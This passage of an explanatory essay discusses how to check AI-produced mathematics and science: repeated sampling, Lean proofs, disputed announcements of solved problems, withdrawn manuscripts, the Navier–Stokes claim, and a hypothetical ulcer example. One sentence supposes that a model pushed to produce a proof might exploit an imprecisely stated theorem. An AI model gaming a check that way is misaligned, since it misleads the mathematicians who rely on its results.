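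Both disproofs contradicted what the people who posed the problems expected. Astra found one in every attempt and the other in half, but Lean accepted both, so the second is as certain as the first. The repeated attempts were still useful because three different routes to the same result give mathematicians more to learn from than one route found several times.

The low counts also show how easily a few attempts can miss a correct answer. If a model finds a proof one time in three, three attempts will all fail about 30% of the time. Astra failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, but it may have been able to solve some of them with more attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a later OpenAI release.

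These counts differ from a resampling test because the budgets and settings varied between attempts, and because Lean rejected every false proof, so a failed attempt produced no answer instead of a contrary one. Astra might have said that conjecture #1 was true in nine short replies out of ten and still disproved it when given a day to work. Researchers could test for this by asking a model for its opinion on each open conjecture twenty times before it starts the long attempt. They could then check how often stable contrarian opinions were right on the conjectures that Lean later settled.

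Failures are visible when the answer is a number. *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, a short report by Naskręcki written with help from Claude Code, describes a calculation with seven conceptual steps. Only one of 11 independent attempts gave the correct integer, although together they covered most of the solution. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model that got each one right 71% of the time would reach the correct answer about once in 11 attempts, so it could understand most of the problem and still look as if it were guessing.

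### Answers that were already known, or wrong

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. *AI and Math State of the Art* recounts that GPT-5 had found ten existing papers and produced no new proofs, and that Thomas Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". Bloom's website listed the problems as open because he did not know of those papers.

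The solutions were correct, so no stability test would have found anything wrong with them. The mistake was thinking they were new. A model will probably repeat a solution it has read more reliably than one it has to discover, so high stability is, if anything, a reason to search the literature. A milder form of the problem appeared in August 2026, when OpenAI published ten mathematical results from Astra. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without proper citation.

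Other results failed because the argument was wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions had not been published. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company at first thought its answer to the second problem was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. For some problems, people at OpenAI had picked the best of a few attempts. Choosing the most convincing attempt by hand tests whether an argument persuades a reader, and a fluent but wrong argument can be persuasive too.

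The largest batch of results is still partly unchecked. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. It withdrew three of them within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). One manuscript contained a sign error, and the other two relied on its faulty construction (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Because the three withdrawn papers shared a mistake, tracing them to their common source mattered more than looking for contradictions between them, which might have found none.

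The three withdrawals out of 722 (0.4%) don't establish the error rate, because nobody could have read the whole batch in a day. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), only about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs at the end of November. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Some of the results contradicted what experts had believed. Those without a Lean proof are best described as open, and running the model again would not settle them.

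### What a formal proof leaves to check

If the proof checker Lean accepts a proof, the theorem holds whether the model finds that proof in every run or in one run out of a million. Some results can be checked without Lean. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when certain systems of polynomials can be reversed. The counterexample is an explicit set of formulas, so a reader can check it by calculation.

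However, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a case where this was difficult. Erdős problem #741 asks about the "density" of a set of numbers, a word with several technical meanings. An earlier AI system disproved the conjecture under one meaning and proved it under another, and under a third it remains open. All the proofs were valid, but the correct answer depended on how "density" was defined, so one could have defended announcing that the AI had "proved" the conjecture or that it had "disproved" it.

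Adamczewski and Bloom took most of the formal statements in their own benchmark from a public collection. They used software to generate 18 others, and Bloom reviewed those. Their checking program also rejects any proof that alters a definition, adds an assumption or proves a slightly different theorem. These precautions matter because a model pushed to produce a proof might exploit an imprecise statement, and could do so in the same way every time.

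The question of what a theorem covers also affects OpenAI's most famous claim. In September 2026, the company announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes OpenAI's account, which says the agents worked on all the open Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million award, and reached this result after about 88 hours. The Lean proof took another 17 hours.

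The official prize description lists four statements, and proving any one of them is enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI claims to have proved statements C and D. Both allow an outside force to act on the fluid. The fluid in OpenAI's result starts at rest, so it needs such a force to move. The theorem does not settle whether a fluid can break down without one.

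Lean has confirmed the 166-page proof, but Gregory Eyink of Johns Hopkins University told Science News that he didn't think any person had completely verified it (*AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*). Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. The result surprised few of them, since many already expected a breakdown and were close to finding one. A person can therefore have excellent reasons to accept an AI's conclusion without understanding why it is true.

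### When only a measurement can decide

A program can't settle the objection to the galaxy paper in the same way, because any recalculation depends on the data, the choice of calibration and the assumptions in the code. Checking claims in biology or medicine often requires a new experiment.

Such checks are less decisive than a proof. Suppose a claim has an 18% chance of being right, and an experiment supports 90% of true claims but also 10% of false ones. A positive result raises the chance to about 66%, so a researcher would need to repeat the experiment or run a different one.

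Laboratory checks also cost more. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that Astra's 3% success rate at $300 per attempt comes to about $10,000 per solved problem. That is affordable because Lean discards the failures at almost no cost. In an experimental field, every wrong idea needs its own paid test, so it matters which ideas are tested first.

Stability can help the astrophysicist choose which objections to test first, but the best order depends on how often insights pass a consistency test. In the earlier example with invented numbers, if insights pass 90% of the time, 18% of the objections that pass are insights, compared with 2% of those that fail. Testing the stable ones first would take about six experiments per insight instead of 50. But if insights pass only 30% of the time, because they are hard to find, 7% of the stable objections are insights, compared with 12.5% of the unstable ones,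 so she should begin with the unstable ones. She would need to know how stable true discoveries are in her field, and the cases from mathematics suggest that this varies widely even between problems of the same kind.

### What causes ulcers?

A medical example shows how the tests would treat a correct idea that most experts don't yet accept. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then showed that a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, causes many of them. If a model trained only on texts from before that discovery were asked 100 times for the main cause of ulcers, it might answer "stress" 97 times and "bacteria" three times.

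| Test | "Stress", 97 samples | "Bacteria", 3 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Wins. | Loses. |
| Harmless rewording | Probably stays near 97. | Probably stays near 3, and may disappear by chance. |
| Cross-examination | Agrees with the model's other medical answers. | Conflicts with the common belief that bacteria cannot live in stomach acid. |
| Truth probe trained on accepted facts | Probably scores high. | Probably scores low. |
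| Other models trained on the same texts | Mostly agree. | Mostly disagree. |
| Trial of antibiotics | Loses support as the main cause. | Gains support. |

Semantic entropy is missing from the table because it is calculated for the whole question, not for each answer. With this split it is only 0.13 nats, which suggests that the model is not confabulating. A tester who draws ten samples has a 74% chance of getting "stress" every time and therefore measuring zero entropy. If the model's first reply were "bacteria", it would get the same low score, so the tester also has to check whether the answer she is judging is the one the model usually gives.

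Rewording the question adds little at these rates, because another 100 samples would contain no "bacteria" answers about 5% of the time by chance. Asking "Could an infection cause ulcers?" would probably bring more answers in favour of infection, but that question contains a hint.

Every test in the table except the trial would favour the wrong answer, "stress". The model learned this systematic error from its sources, and the answer's stability reflects how widely doctors believed it. The three other answers contain the truth, but they aren't necessarily insights, because the model may have learned that bacteria cause many diseases and occasionally guess that they cause this one.

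Reading the reasons would help to tell the difference. The old literature included pathologists' reports of spiral bacteria in human stomachs, and doctors treated ulcers with bismuth, which kills bacteria. If the three answers connect these facts, the tester can put the connection into a new prompt, leave out the conclusion, and sample again. If the model then answers "bacteria" in 80 of 100 samples, that would suggest that noticing the connection was the rare step and that the rest of the argument follows reliably.

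The model might also be following any suggestion it receives, so the tester needs a control. She could supply equally specific facts that point to a different cause, such as that ulcers run in families. If the model then names inheritance as the cause just as readily, the 80 answers show little more than that it follows suggestions.

A good result would justify a cheap first check, such as looking for the bacteria in stomach samples from patients with and without ulcers. If the bacteria were more common in the patients with ulcers, researchers could run a trial to see whether antibiotics stop ulcers from returning. Even a successful trial would not rule out a role for stress or show that infection causes every ulcer, since drugs such as aspirin can also cause them.
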